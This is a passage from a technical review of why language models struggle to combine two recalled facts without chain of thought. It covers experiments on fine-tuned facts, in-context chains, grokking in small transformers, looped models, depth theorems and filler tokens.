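The observed 20 percent is about 31 percent of that, so the models failed on roughly 69 percent of the pairs for which they knew both facts, assuming none of the right answers were lucky guesses. This compositionality gap is large, but it is far from the complete failure with two invented facts.

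The mixed result is compatible with a depth limit but doesn't confirm one, because the close match depends on an assumed gap between layers. Under the layer-order explanation, if half of the known pairs were in the right order, accuracy should be about 32 percent, which is higher than observed. If the second fact must also sit at least eight layers above the first, the predicted accuracy for a 32-layer model drops to about 19 percent, almost exactly the observed figure.

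Balesni and colleagues also found that accuracy and loss differed substantially with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer. As with countries and years in real-world questions, a single overall rate may not describe any type of question well.

The comparison between mixed and invented pairs is more informative about the depth explanation than the 20 percent is. In both cases a model learns the first fact by fine-tuning and has to carry the result to a second fact. If fine-tuned facts were always recalled too late for another lookup, the model would fail the Kevin questions too. Part of the difference must therefore come from the second fact or from the bridge entity that connects the two. Python appears in an enormous number of pretraining documents, both as an answer and as a subject, whereas Hay is the answer to one fact and the subject of another. One proposed cause is a mismatch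 between a name's output and input forms, which may affect Hay more than Python.

The two experiments also differ in their training settings. For the invented couples, the open models went through the data once at a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00002. For the mixed facts, the researchers went through the data 20 times at a learning rate of 0.00000075. Slower, more repeated training could change how a model stores a fact, whether or not the second fact is real. To attribute the whole difference in results to the second fact, the researchers would need to train invented and mixed pairs with identical settings.

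The invented fact also comes first in all of the mixed pairs, so they show that a model can go from a new fact to a familiar one, but not the reverse. To test the reverse, one could teach a model an invented fact about Python's creator, such as the name of his first teacher, and then ask for the first teacher of the person who created Python.

### Two hops over facts in the prompt

If the prompt contains both facts, a model doesn't need to recall them and only has to connect them. For example, the prompt might say that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Balesni and colleagues found that models can connect such facts without a chain of thought, even when the facts are invented. Other studies from the same year suggest that this ability is less robust than it looks.

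Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two-hop questions in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* A typical prompt states that A is the father of B and that B is the father of C, and the model has to name A's grandchild. Language models answered correctly when the prompt contained only this chain. When the researchers added a second chain, in which D is the father of E and E is the father of F, the models guessed at random between C and F. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all without instruction training, did this.

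To find out why a model could do so well on one version and so poorly on the other, Guo and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each input contained five chains in random order, followed by the first member of one of them, and the model had to output the last member of that chain. Over roughly the first 400 training steps, it learned to guess among the five possible endings. After about 800 steps, it abruptly began answering correctly nearly every time.

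The researchers worked out how the model guesses. In a statement such as "A→B", call A the parent and B the child. In the first layer, each child's position copies its parent. In the second layer, each child's position collects all the parents that came before it. In the third layer, the final position adds up the contents of all the children's positions, which raises the score of each child and lowers the score of each collected parent. B is a child in "A→B" but a parent in "B→C", so the two effects cancel. C is never a parent, so nothing lowers its score. The same is true of the last member of every other chain, so the model chooses among all the endings with roughly equal probability.

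This procedure never follows a link from one fact to the next. It identifies which names come last in a chain, and with only one chain in the prompt, that is enough to be right every time. For k chains of this kind, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = 1/k

or 100 percent for one chain, 50 percent for two and 20 percent for five.

After the switch, the model reasons in two hops. The first layer still attaches each parent to its child. In the second layer, the final position, which holds A, attends to the child whose parent was A and copies B from it. In the third layer, it attends to the child whose parent was B and retrieves C. Each hop takes one layer after the initial copying layer, so k hops need k + 1 layers. Guo and colleagues note that theorists had proposed a mechanism that needs fewer layers for long chains, but the model didn't learn it.

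Three layers were therefore enough for two hops over facts in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and still guessed, so a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for its failure. The toy model is much simpler than a language model. It works with arbitrary symbols instead of sentences, and Guo and colleagues found that its MLP sublayers had almost no effect on its accuracy. But it shows that a transformer can have enough layers for a task and still guess for part of its training.

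Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports a similar weakness in models trained from scratch on ordinary text, most of them on one trillion tokens. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and included transformers and several other architectures. The two-hop test consists of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 percent accuracy.

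Without any additional text, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50 percent. If a model that doesn't find the right link picks one of the three years at random, a score of 50 percent means that it followed the link on about a quarter of the questions:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50

Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. Results were similar for different question wordings and for other attributes, such as cities or colleges.

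The models could easily find a single stated fact but had difficulty using one stated fact to find another. When the prompt stated five people's years of birth and asked for one of them, all 24 configurations trained on one trillion tokens got at least 99.1 percent right without additional text. With 500 tokens of Wikipedia text added, the transformers still got at least 99.5 percent right.

These results seem to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' success with facts in the prompt. The number of competing facts may account for much of the difference. If a prompt describes only one couple, "Showing" is the only birthplace in it, and a model could give the right answer without connecting Russ to Hay. Allen-Zhu always included three possible years, and Guo and colleagues saw accuracy collapse as soon as they added a second chain. Success with one couple is good evidence that the model identified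 the kind of answer needed, but it can't show that the model connected the two people to find it.

The models also differed in their training. Balesni and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, and gave them solved examples in the prompt. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining on one trillion tokens, which is little by current standards. Allen-Zhu puts the training budget of Llama 3.1 8B at about 15 times that of the study's 8-billion-parameter models. But more pretraining doesn't reliably remove the problem, since Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that guessed when Guo and colleagues added a distracting chain. Neither Balesni and colleagues nor Allen-Zhu tested models anywhere near the size of today's strongest systems.

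The two studies support different remedies. Allen-Zhu recommends including two-hop examples in the pretraining data from early on, arguing that such skills are hard to add later. This advice is based partly on earlier experiments with other skills, such as correcting one's own errors in mathematics, where fine-tuning worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. Guo and colleagues, however, report that very few fine-tuning steps were enough for language models to ignore distracting chains. They had also predicted that a model fine-tuned with one distracting chain would cope with several, and report that their tests confirmed this.

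Both could be right if fine-tuning quickly teaches a model to handle one format, while a general habit of following links takes much longer to form. The repair was easy, whereas the models in the experiment with the invented couples saw 13,500 examples of immediate two-hop answers (450 triplets, each in 30 wordings) and still learned nothing that carried over to new couples. When the facts are in the prompt, a model can at least read the name "Hay" instead of having to produce it internally.

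## Why upper layers often cannot use a bridge entity they receive

A model may identify John Lennon with layers still remaining and yet fail to find Yoko Ono, for two possible reasons. The storage explanation is that only the lower layers hold the fact that Lennon married Ono. The format explanation, proposed by Balesni and colleagues, is that the upper layers may hold the fact too, but the representation of Lennon they receive is suited to output rather than lookup.

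To tell these apart, several groups have trained small transformers from scratch on invented symbols, choosing every fact and question that the network sees.

### A two-hop circuit that forms late in training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 random facts linking it to other entities, 40,000 in all. The researchers built two-hop training examples from 95 percent of these facts, called practised facts here. The other 5 percent, called isolated facts, appeared in training only as single facts.

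After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted more than 99 percent of its training data but had never got more than 9.2 percent of new combinations of practised facts right. It had apparently memorised the two-hop examples one by one. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all the new combinations correctly. Researchers call this kind of late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

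Each question had three tokens: an entity, the first relation and the second relation. To trace the computation, the researchers replaced individual hidden states with states from runs that differed in one token, and counted how often the prediction changed. In the fully trained network, the layers up to layer 5 retrieve the first fact and leave the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. Layers 6 to 8 combine it with the second relation and retrieve the answer. The bridge entity was already present at layer 5 before grokking began, but its influence on the answer grew during grokking.

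Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting how many facts each method has to store. Let S be the number of single facts, T the number of two-hop training facts, and U the number of different facts that serve as a second hop. Then

memorising stores S + T facts

the two-hop circuit stores S + U facts

because the circuit needs an extra copy of each second-hop fact in the upper layers. With 7.2 two-hop facts for every practised single fact, T is 273,600. Memorising then takes 313,600 stored facts, while the circuit takes at most 78,000. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the cheaper method in the long run. As this account predicts, stronger weight decay made grokking faster. So did a higher ratio of two-hop to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7 percent of new combinations right before it had finished fitting its training data.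 Adding more entities at a constant ratio made no difference.

The same count may explain why the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on 693 invented couples never learned to combine facts. The training data contain 1,386 single facts and 450 two-hop facts, and each two-hop fact uses a different second fact. Both methods therefore need 1,836 stored facts, so the circuit saves no storage. The count is only a rough guide, since these models were already pretrained and were fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

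Long training may matter less than this account implies. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines transformers that reuse their layers and reports that, on practised material, a network follows the same reasoning path before and after grokking. On this view, grokking fits memorised facts into an existing structure. The paper also reports that a grokked network need not reason through the two-hop circuit, and that the circuit can form without grokking.

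### Facts that never served as a second hop

Wang and colleagues also asked two-hop questions that combined two isolated facts, and accuracy stayed at zero even after two million training steps. The bridge entity was present at layer 5 for these questions too, so the first hop had worked. They favour the storage explanation, which is that training does not reward the network for copying a fact into the upper layers if it never uses that fact as a second hop.

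A comparison task supports this explanation. The network learned facts such as people's ages and then had to say which of two people was younger. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, and the network retrieved both in its lower layers. After grokking, it could compare people even when the facts about them were isolated. Similarly, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could usually add two recalled numbers but could rarely use the sum to look up an element.

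Two-hop questions can also mix a practised fact with an isolated one. Ye, Yao and colleagues tested these combinations in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), also with eight layers and 40,000 single facts. After 3.5 million training steps, their network had these results:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
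|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | essentially perfect |
| isolated | practised | over 80% |
| practised | isolated | almost zero |
| isolated | isolated | almost zero |

The network first memorised the training data, then generalised to new pairs of practised facts. It learned to combine pairs with an isolated first fact only much later, and never learned to combine pairs with an isolated second fact.

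Ye and colleagues narrowed down the cause by removing some practised facts from the second-hop position in every training question while still using them as first hops. The network then failed on questions that needed one of these facts as the second hop, but its other answers were unaffected. Facts that served as a second hop more often in training also became usable earlier.

A network like this could learn that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono and use that fact to answer "Where was John Lennon's spouse born?" But it would still fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" unless some training question had required it to find Lennon's spouse after first working out that the person described was Lennon.

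### Readable but not yet usable

The model takes a long time to solve questions that combine an isolated first fact with a practised second fact, and storage can't explain the delay. Midway through training, the upper layers can already use the practised second fact, since they do so whenever the first fact is also practised. Something must therefore be wrong with the bridge entity they receive.

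The bridge entity is usually present. Ye and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 5 at this stage and could read the entity in 81.3 percent of cases where it came from an isolated fact. When they let the remaining layers process the state first, the rate rose to 98.6 percent. Even in the memorising stage, when the network could not yet combine facts, they could read bridge entities from practised facts with the logit lens in 92.1 percent of cases.

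The researchers tested whether a state was usable as well as readable by inserting it into another question. With familiar facts, this would mean taking the state for "the performer of *Imagine*" and inserting it into a question about the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*. If the network then answered "Liverpool", where Lennon was born, it had used the inserted state to represent Lennon in a new lookup. In the memorising stage, these insertions almost never succeeded. After the network had begun to generalise, they succeeded mostly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation.

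Zhang and colleagues' swap test bears more directly on format. They replaced a bridge entity's state with one that a different single fact had produced. Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. Swaps using states from practised facts began to work at about the time the network learned to combine two practised facts. Swaps using states from isolated facts began to work later, as the network learned to handle an isolated first fact.

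This test changes only the source of the bridge entity. The network was trained on the second fact, so a failed swap is good evidence that the same entity can arrive in a form that the upper layers can't use.

Ye and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much these forms differ. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each bridge entity, they averaged the layer-5 states from practised facts and compared every state with this average. States from practised facts converged first. States from isolated facts moved toward the same average later, and as their similarity to it increased, so did accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact.

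The attention mask helps to explain why isolated first facts improve at all. Unlike the English phrase "the performer of Imagine", a single fact in the symbolic data begins with an entity followed by a relation, and so does a two-hop question. The mask keeps the network from seeing the second relation yet, so the hidden states up to that point are identical. Learning a single fact therefore shapes the same state that a two-hop question will use. A second hop gets no such help, because its input is a hidden state rather than the entity's token.

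This help depends on the share of facts that are practised. The network learned to use isolated first facts when Ye and colleagues made 80 percent of the facts practised, but not when they made 50 or 30 percent practised.

A network can also use a state without being able to name the entity it represents. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions but not on the single facts behind them. At first, the network could name some of the bridge entities in those facts when asked directly, but it then lost this ability while its two-hop answers kept improving.

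### What single facts teach the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues describe the failure with isolated second facts somewhat differently from Wang and colleagues. They argue that single facts train the upper layers only to turn an already retrieved entity into output. Given "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers retrieve Ono and the upper layers just prepare her name. But given "Imagine, performer, spouse", the upper layers receive Lennon and would have to look up his spouse, which the single fact never trained them to do.

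To test this, the researchers asked how simple the work of the upper layers is. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the final hidden state at the relation's position from the state after layer n,

h(r, 8) ≈ W h(r, n)

and checked the prediction on new examples. For single facts, the fit from layer 5 was nearly perfect. A single linear map can't look up a different random answer for each of thousands of pairs of entity and relation, so the lookup must have happened already. For two-hop questions, the fit from layer 5 was much worse, as one would expect if the second lookup was still to come.

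They also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on single facts fell only slightly when the relation could not attend to the entity in those layers, but two-hop accuracy fell to nearly zero when the second relation could not attend to the position that holds the bridge entity.

Both tests show that the upper layers don't need to look anything up when the network answers a single fact. They don't directly show what those layers would do with a bridge entity in another form. But if the upper layers never look up an isolated fact, nothing would cause them to store it, which would give a reason for the missing storage that Wang and colleagues proposed. This adds little support for the format explanation in this case, because the bridge entity from a practised first fact already works well with other second facts.

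### Two repairs

Zhang and colleagues first tried to repair the network by training only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. For each entity and relation, they collected the hidden states that two-hop training questions produced at layer 5, fed these states into layer 6, and trained the upper layers to output the right entity. The training data included no two-hop questions containing isolated facts, yet the network's accuracy on such questions improved substantially. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run.

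This repair both puts the missing facts in the upper layers and supplies them in the right form, so it can't separate the effect of storage from that of format. A variant in an appendix comes closer to doing so. Alongside the usual training, the researchers fed the ordinary input vectors for all single facts directly into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers on them. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent with a practised first fact and an isolated second one. But it fell from over 80 percent to about 6 percent with an isolated first fact and a practised second one, and reached only about 4 percent with two isolated facts. Storing the facts higher up was enough only when the first hop produced a reliable bridge state.

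The other repair is to make the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that layer 5 matches layer 1, layer 6 matches layer 2, and so on. The result is a small looped transformer, in which any fact stored in the lower half is also stored in the upper half. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2-like and Llama-like looped models on symbols and on natural-language facts.

| Model and data | Both facts practised | Only second practised | Only first practised | Both isolated |
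|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, natural language | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, natural language | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues had earlier tried the same kind of sharing. Their network learned to combine two isolated facts, but much more slowly than two practised ones. The upper layers had access to the isolated facts throughout, so storage alone wasn't enough. The bridge entity also had to be in a form the shared layers could read.

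Zhang and colleagues found signs of this change in form. In the ordinary network, the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of −0.003 to the layer-1 state produced when the network reads the entity as a token. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81. For the relation, it rose from 0.31 to 0.85. When they compared layer 4 with the raw input vectors instead, similarity rose for the entity but fell for the relation.

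The loop also shows that the ordinary network didn't fail simply because it had too few layers. Both networks apply eight layers in sequence, and the looped one has half as many sets of layer weights. The ordinary network's upper half was deep enough for a second lookup, but those layers had no copy of the second fact that they could retrieve from a hidden state. This is consistent with the late-resolution hypothesis's claim that lower layers hold facts that upper layers lack.

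In an appendix to the same paper, a looped model with four shared layers scores about 60 percent on two isolated facts and 80 percent on an isolated first fact, well below the 84 and 97 percent in the table. The table's higher scores may come from a deeper network. The researchers report that looped models with more layers did better on isolated second facts, and that a four-layer one reached only about 10 percent when both facts were isolated.

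The natural-language results also come from unusually favourable data. The researchers extracted facts around 100 well-connected people from Wikidata5M and again used 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised fact, whereas they cite an estimate of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, an existing multi-hop dataset. They limited shortcuts by letting no answer account for more than a fifth of the questions with a given pair of relations. But their comparison on these data includes only looped models, so it doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

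Writing out the intermediate step still works better. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained with a written chain of thought on the same kind of symbolic data reached nearly 100 percent accuracy at combining two isolated facts.

### Rereading the experiments with invented facts

The four combinations help explain the fine-tuning results of Balesni and colleagues. For the held-out couples, such as Russ and Hay, both facts were isolated, so the results from the small networks would lead us to expect failure. The couples are an even harder case because Hay appears in no other facts, whereas every bridge entity in the symbolic data also appears in many practised facts.

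In the question about who created Kevin's favourite programming language, only the first fact was isolated. Text on the internet very likely mentions Python's creator in contexts that identify the language indirectly, so the model would have practised using this as a second fact. Small networks can learn to combine an isolated first fact with a practised second one, which is consistent with the partial success of about 20 percent. The way isolated first facts become usable may also apply here, because Python already has a well-established internal form and the new fact about Kevin only needs to produce it.

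If this reading is right, a model should fail in the reverse order, when the first fact is familiar and the second is newly learned, as the small networks fail with isolated second facts.

### The reverse order in a pretrained model

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested the reverse order, and the prediction failed. They taught OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, invented facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model knew from pretraining that the temple is in Tokyo, so only the second fact was new. As the model learned the new facts, it also got better at the two-hop questions. It improved too when only the first fact was new, where it learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to name the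 language spoken in his city.

The improvement is in rank, a less demanding measure than accuracy. For each question, Feng and colleagues ordered all the answers in the test set by the probability the model gave them and counted how many came ahead of the right one. A fall in the average rank shows that the model linked the right name to the temple better than before, since making all the new names more probable would not improve their order. Rank does not measure how often the model would have said "John Doe". The result also depended on the learning rate, and the researchers concentrated on the rates at which the model generalised most reliably.

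They then looked for the parts of the network that hold the new facts. If R is a score for the right answer, such as its log probability, then the importance of a component C is

I(C) = R(pretrained model with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(pretrained model)

where C is an attention head or an MLP at a particular layer and token position. The researchers calculated an approximation of this quantity for every component. For new first facts, the important components were MLPs in early and middle layers, at the tokens that name the first entity. For new second facts, they were MLPs in late layers, at the last token.

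So fine-tuning put a usable copy of the mayor's name in the upper layers, even though the training text stated it only as a single fact. Restricting fine-tuning to certain layers confirmed the pattern. Fine-tuning only the early layers let the model use the new facts as first hops but not as second hops, and fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* offers similar evidence. Its method transfers selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one while it processes a prompt. The researchers found that models retrieve fine-tuned facts by two routes, one at the tokens that name an entity and one at the last token before the answer. Sometimes either route was enough alone, and sometimes the model needed both. A model that can retrieve facts at the last token has a better chance of using one as a second hop than the small networks had, because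 those networks resolved single facts entirely in their lower layers.

Pretraining may make the difference. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use stored facts when it trains on consequences of facts it has already stored. If a model has stored the fact that Lennon married Ono and then trains on a sentence saying that the singer of "Imagine" was photographed with his wife, Yoko Ono, it can reduce its prediction error by using the stored fact. When they trained OLMo-7b and similar models further, this kind of generalisation failed if all the consequences came before the facts. In the small networks, by contrast, training to use one fact in the second step did not help the networks use another.

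The reverse-order result also narrows down why two-hop reasoning failed on the invented couples. It can succeed when the second fact is new, as with the mayor of Tokyo, or when the first is new, as with Kevin and Python. In all of these cases, though, the model had already learned the bridge entity before fine-tuning, which is not true of Hay. Reasoning about the couples failed even when Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store first facts in lower layers and second facts in higher ones, which is close to the arrangement that Feng and colleagues found to work for each kind of fact separately.

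If the failures occur because the bridge entity is unfamiliar, that would favour the format explanation, since a model may have no settled internal form for Hay that both lookups share. But the experiments differ in their measures and training settings, and every success so far includes one fact from pretraining. An experiment could separate these possibilities by teaching a model two new facts that share a familiar bridge entity, each in a separate document. For example, the model could learn that Russ lives in Tokyo and that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and then be asked for the mayor of Russ's city.

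### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on small networks show that a transformer can retrieve a fact perfectly and form the right bridge entity, yet still fail to combine them. They also show that changing the training or sharing weights can fix this without adding depth. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failure occurs in a large model. For example, the small networks always failed when the second fact was new, but OLMo-7b does not always fail in that case.

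Model size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that larger models learned in fewer steps but generalised to the same kinds of questions as smaller ones. Ye and colleagues repeated their training with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and saw the same three stages, though accuracy on isolated first facts fluctuated a lot. The model's states for each bridge entity became consistent well before accuracy rose, so it apparently had to learn the second lookup separately.

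The training data differ more. In the symbolic experiments, each entity is usually a single token, facts are random, and one type of question makes up most of the training. Language models are trained on facts in many wordings and contexts, and most of their training text appears only a few times. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance for large models. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) find that the amount of training data a small network needs grows exponentially with the number of hops, although starting with easier questions reduces that amount.

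Pretrained models also seem able to recall facts that they cannot use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which support new inferences after fine-tuning, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. Whether a fact is linearly readable in the model before fine-tuning is a better predictor of its group than how well the model recalls it. The study tests statistical guesses from related facts rather than two-hop questions, so it supports the format explanation only indirectly.

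The effect of practice may carry over too, which could help explain why models combine facts much better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. People often write about the capital or anthem of a country they have identified indirectly, but rarely about who hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born. To test this in a model whose training text is public, researchers could count how often each fact appears as the second step of such a description and check whether the count predicts two-hop accuracy among facts the model recalls equally well.

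## How many steps a fixed depth allows, and what adds more

If each lookup takes d layers and can start only after the one before it finishes, k lookups need about k × d layers. A model with L layers can then do at most L/d (rounded down) lookups in one forward pass. The values of d in this table are illustrative.

| Layers per lookup (d) | Lookups in 32 layers | Lookups in 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
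| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 2 | 5 |

Two hops fit in every case. Biran and colleagues also found that in LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions, with 20 of the 32 layers still to come. Patchscopes may date the first hop too early, but even if the bridge entity appeared at layer 16, 16 layers would remain for the second hop. A simple shortage of layers therefore doesn't explain why models fail at two hops.

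The count assumes that every layer can do every lookup, which is false under the late-resolution hypothesis. If only the lower layers store the fact of whom Lennon married, adding 20 more layers on top would not help unless training also stored that fact in them.

### What the theorems rule out

Theorists study the limits of transformers by comparing them with circuits of simple gates. One such gate, the threshold gate, outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

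*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, assuming that each number inside the network has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any practical model uses. If TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, as most theorists believe, then no such transformer can solve all systems of linear equations.

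This limit applies only as inputs become very long. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when inputs are short. Their proof also doesn't cover chain of thought, in which a model reads its own earlier output.

The theorem doesn't rule out two-hop recall. With N entities and R relations, there are at most N × R² two-hop questions, and a large enough network could store all the answers. The eight-layer network that Wang and colleagues trained did more than store answers, since it correctly answered combinations that were absent from its training data.

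Fixed depth becomes an obstacle when the number of steps grows with the input. One example is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path links two points in a network of any size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can do this if its depth grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the problem.

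### Eight links in three rounds

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied chains whose links are all in the prompt. In their task, one hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the token after it. Take the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last "a" before the final one is in sixth place and is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The last "b" before that one is in fourth place and is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

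They proved that a transformer with one attention head per layer can follow k hops with

depth = ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. The saving comes from pointer doubling. Suppose a chain of eight links runs from A to I. At first, each position knows only the next link. In each round, every position looks up where its target points and adopts that as its own new target, which doubles the length of its jump.

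| Stage | Links per jump | Jumps that lead from A to I |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
| Round 1 | 2 | A→C, C→E, E→G, G→I |
| Round 2 | 4 | A→E, E→I |
| Round 3 | 8 | A→I |

The network needs five layers: two to set up the one-link pointers and three to double them. The step-by-step method that Guo and colleagues found in their toy transformer would need nine. With 32 layers, the formula allows more than two billion hops, far more than any prompt could contain.

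Transformers can learn this doubling method. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for eight and six for 16. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate pointers in the proof. Doubling offered less advantage in the toy transformer that Guo and colleagues trained, since either method takes three layers for two hops.

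Doubling is probably close to optimal. The researchers proved that, for long chains, a transformer of limited width needs depth at least proportional to log k. The proof depends on an unproven but widely used conjecture about how many rounds of communication parallel computers need to tell one large ring from two smaller ones.

### Why doubling is expensive for stored facts

Doubling works in a prompt because each link has its own position, and the network can update all the positions at once. A question about stored facts has no such positions. In "the native country of the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'", no token stands for Lennon or Ono. The network could save a step by joining "Lennon's spouse" to "Ono's native country" early, but it can't yet select those two facts from all the others it has stored.

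One solution would be to store the longer jumps as well. The dataset of Wang and colleagues has 2,000 entities with about 20 facts each, which makes 40,000 single facts, about 800,000 two-hop paths and about 320 million four-hop paths. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that small models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Picking out one of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so a model would need roughly 220,000 parameters to store the single facts, 4.4 million for the two-hop paths and 1.8 billion for the four-hop paths. This estimate is crude, but it shows how quickly the number of parameters grows with the number of hops.

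A model could also hold the whole network of facts in its hidden states. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer that repeats its layer can then decide whether a path of up to D links connects two entities. The number of loops grows with log D, even if the model's weights hold some of the links. But each hidden state must contain 2n numbers for n entities, so a million entities would require two million, compared with about 7,000 in DeepSeek V3, a very large open model. The proof also removes the attention mask, and the researchers don't claim it explains how real models behave.

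The number of hops that small networks can learn to make through stored facts seems to grow steadily with depth rather than exponentially. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that repeat the same four layers, using 2,000 facts about 200 entities. They started with two-hop questions and added a hop whenever a model reached 95 percent accuracy. The model learned up to 13 hops with six repetitions (24 layers in sequence) and up to 16 with eight (32 layers).

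So in these networks, d is about 2 layers per lookup. They had little else to learn, and a language model with millions of facts in varied wording may need many more. Still, the result makes it even less likely that language models fail at two hops because they have too few layers.

### What returns to the lower layers

There are several ways to give a model more computation before it answers. They differ mainly in what they return to the lower layers.

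| Method | What returns to lower layers | Extra layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one chosen token per pass | a full stack for each written token |
| Filler tokens | nothing | none |
| Back attention | selected hidden states from higher layers | one more pass through the layers above |
| Recurrent depth | hidden states at every position | the repeated layers, once per extra loop |

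A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can use up to (T + 1) × L layers in sequence. In a 32-layer model, writing three tokens raises that limit from 32 to 128. This takes longer, because each token has to wait for the previous one. Each token also carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 129,000, about the size of DeepSeek V3's, conveys at most 17 bits. That is still enough to identify an intermediate answer such as John Lennon, and the token arrives in a form that the lower layers can process.

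Writing tokens can be an inefficient substitute for depth. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k hops in their task, unless it is extremely wide. A deeper model can follow the same chain in about log2 k layers without writing anything.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers in Greenblatt's tests, give the model more positions but no more layers.

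In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) analysed filler tokens in an idealised transformer whose heads attend only to the best-matching positions. They showed that with a fixed number of layers and enough filler, this transformer can solve every problem in TC0 but nothing outside it. The filler acts as storage. For example, n² filler tokens give the model a separate place to check each pair of positions in an input of length n.

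If the model also gains depth by repeating its layers a number of times proportional to log n, it can solve problems such as graph connectivity, which fixed-depth models probably can't. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results depend on depth and numerical precision, and hardly at all on several other design choices.

In principle, filler tokens could make pointer doubling possible for stored facts, if the model assigned each entity its own filler position and looked up every entity's links at once. This would take at least as many filler tokens as entities.

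In practice, models use filler in a simpler way. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task has two hops, such as recalling the capital of the Indian state of Haryana and then giving the last letter of that city's name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
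|---|---|---|
| Last letter of a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, ascending numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as we would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

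Filler adds no serial depth, yet the biggest gain came on the chain of equations, where each value depends on the one before it. The questions that the models solved only with filler must therefore already have fitted within their depth, as with Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's tests. The extra positions may help the models carry out the steps more reliably.

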